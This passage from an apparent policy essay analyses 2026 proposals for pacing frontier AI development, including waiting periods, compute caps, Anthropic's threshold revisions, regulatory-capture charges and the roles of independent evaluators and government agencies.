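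The waiting period avoids many of the problems of an acceleration threshold. It starts with each new model, so no one needs a baseline period, a forecast of when progress will double, or proof that AI caused the doubling. Someone still has to decide what "significantly" means, and a company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

The wait also matters more when progress is faster. If a new generation of models arrives every 20 weeks, the pace OpenAI's framework implies for 2024, a wait of 60 to 90 days lasts about half a generation. If one arrives every four weeks, the same wait lasts two to three generations, so a company would be doing its research with models well behind its best one.

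In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every small improvement from January 2027. The wait would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and AI that outperforms top experts in nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are very uncertain. If they are right, the wait could give legislators a few more months, but not the year or more they usually need.

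Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, and that the pretraining delay adds only two or three days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically supposes that the most dangerous capabilities are still six model generations away once self-improvement takes off, in which case waiting 14 days per generation would add up to 12 weeks.

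Another approach is to replace the capability threshold with a limit on the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, and would check compliance through logs of what every chip is doing. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%. They concede that companies could cheat the basic version, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. A share of computing power is easier to audit than a model's research ability, though the cap would also apply when the risk was low.

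| Proposal | What triggers it | Who measures |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Fist and colleagues | Thresholds for risky automated research, still to be set | Unspecified; CAISI would write guidelines |
| OpenAI's common limits | A level of pretraining loss, combined with other measurements | Each company |
| Amodei, waiting period | Each significantly more capable model | Unspecified; an agency could lengthen the wait |
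| Amodei, power to block | A capability threshold reached without matching safety | Government agencies or licensed testers |
| Dean and Larsen | Nothing; the cap always applies | Company logs and auditors |

### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself and burden its rivals. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, had already argued that slowing the frontier would protect Anthropic's position. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

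The charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit the waiting period well. The wait applies to companies that train a significantly better frontier model, so it hurts the leader most and gives followers time to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes with approval that Amodei also wants federal law to mainly set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and that he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for one weak national rule and protection from lawsuits.

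The charge is more convincing about measurement and fixed costs. A company that already houses evaluators, writes risk assessments and secures its models would find these requirements easier to meet. If the law adopted Anthropic's tests, its definition of a doubling or its preferred evaluators, rivals would have to meet standards designed around Anthropic's models. Legislators can reduce this risk by not letting any one company control the definitions, which matters even if Amodei's motives are entirely good.

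### Should companies be free to revise their commitments?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, has defended the move away from firm commitments. He argues that a commitment helps if its drafters predict the future well, but can otherwise force a company to do things that aren't good for safety. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because it got busy teams to work towards a clear goal. But the next level was widely understood to require security against theft by states. Anthropic's leadership thought models might reach that level within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in time without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years.

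He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high either. He thinks that if Anthropic stopped there while competitors carried on, outsiders might see it as a false alarm. A rule with such serious consequences also puts pressure on the people who assess the risk.

Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic was right to announce the change rather than quietly ignore its old promises. But people had relied on those promises, he argued, for example when deciding whether to work for the company or how hard to criticise it. He argued that if a commitment depends on what competitors do, the company should say so from the start. In his view, the rewritten policy contained only statements of intent, and other companies now had less reason to make sacrifices for safety.

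Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research three times in 2026, which allows a partial test of both views. In February it dropped the lower level, in April it settled what "doubling" meant, and in July it excluded a doubling that only makes up for a slowdown. On Karnofsky's view, experience will expose mistakes worth fixing. The April change fits that view, because it removed an ambiguity that would have remained if the company could never edit its text.

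But all three changes either made a threshold harder to cross or removed one. If each change had been equally likely to make the policy stricter or looser, there would have been a one in eight chance that all three loosened it. This is weak evidence of bias, but we should expect this pattern when a company edits the rules it has to obey.

In November, Anthropic declared a crossing anyway, which someone with a purely cynical view of the company wouldn't have predicted. Its policy attaches few new duties to a crossing, so the declaration added little burden. This supports Karnofsky's point that people assess risk more honestly when the answer doesn't force them to stop. It also means that Anthropic hasn't yet had to choose between declaring a crossing and continuing its work, which was Mowshowitz's main concern.

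Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to let someone revise a threshold, but it doesn't show that the company should have that power.

### Who could decide?

The people with the best access to the evidence usually have the least independence.

| Who decides | Access | Independence | Speed | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Complete | None | Days or weeks | Chooses what to release |
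| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No payment, but social ties | About three months for its 2026 assessment | No veto, but some required redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | Outside organisations | Agreements signed in November 2026 | Yes, with redactions and possible delays |
| A government body | Whatever the law grants | From the company, but not from politics | Depends on staff | Depends on the law |

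Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access in October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

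On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that even METR's arrangement can't work. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says METR would probably have to recuse itself if it had to be as independent as a financial auditor. METR has shown some independence, since it called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate and reported in November that the company might have crossed its threshold by July. But Gyges is right that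 METR lacks authority, because Anthropic can end the arrangement and METR can't make it do anything.

A government body could have that authority, but only if the law grants it and provides enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a proposed framework in which CAISI must test every frontier model but can't block any. Developers can release a model if the test isn't finished by a deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. The institute adds that because there are only about five leading companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors.

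In the best arrangement, embedded evaluators measure progress because they have the necessary access. A government agency decides whether AI has crossed the threshold and revises the tests and the level, because it can require companies to act. The legislature fixes the baseline and states what danger the threshold is for, so the agency can't quietly change either. Companies supply data and can propose revisions. While a new wording is under discussion, evaluators should report results under both the old and new wording, so that everyone can see whether the change would affect the agency's decision.

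The agency should be able to make a threshold stricter immediately but have to wait a full review period before relaxing it. A few weeks under an overly strict threshold would delay companies somewhat, but under a lax one AI may reach a dangerous level before anyone corrects the mistake. To prevent abuse, an emergency tightening should lapse after perhaps 90 days unless the agency confirms it and publishes its reasons. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for blocking models, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions.

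Annual reviews, as in California's law and Anthropic's June proposal, would be too slow. If acceleration minus one doubles every three months, it grows sixteenfold between annual reviews. The agency should review the threshold every quarter and whenever a developer reports a significantly more capable model.

Congress could also stop states from correcting a bad threshold. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft with a similar override that would also let the federal government block unsafe models. One national threshold would be simpler for companies than several state ones, but if Congress chose a bad number, no state could set a better one until the override ended. California,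 New York and Illinois each took less than three years to get from a signed bill to duties that apply.
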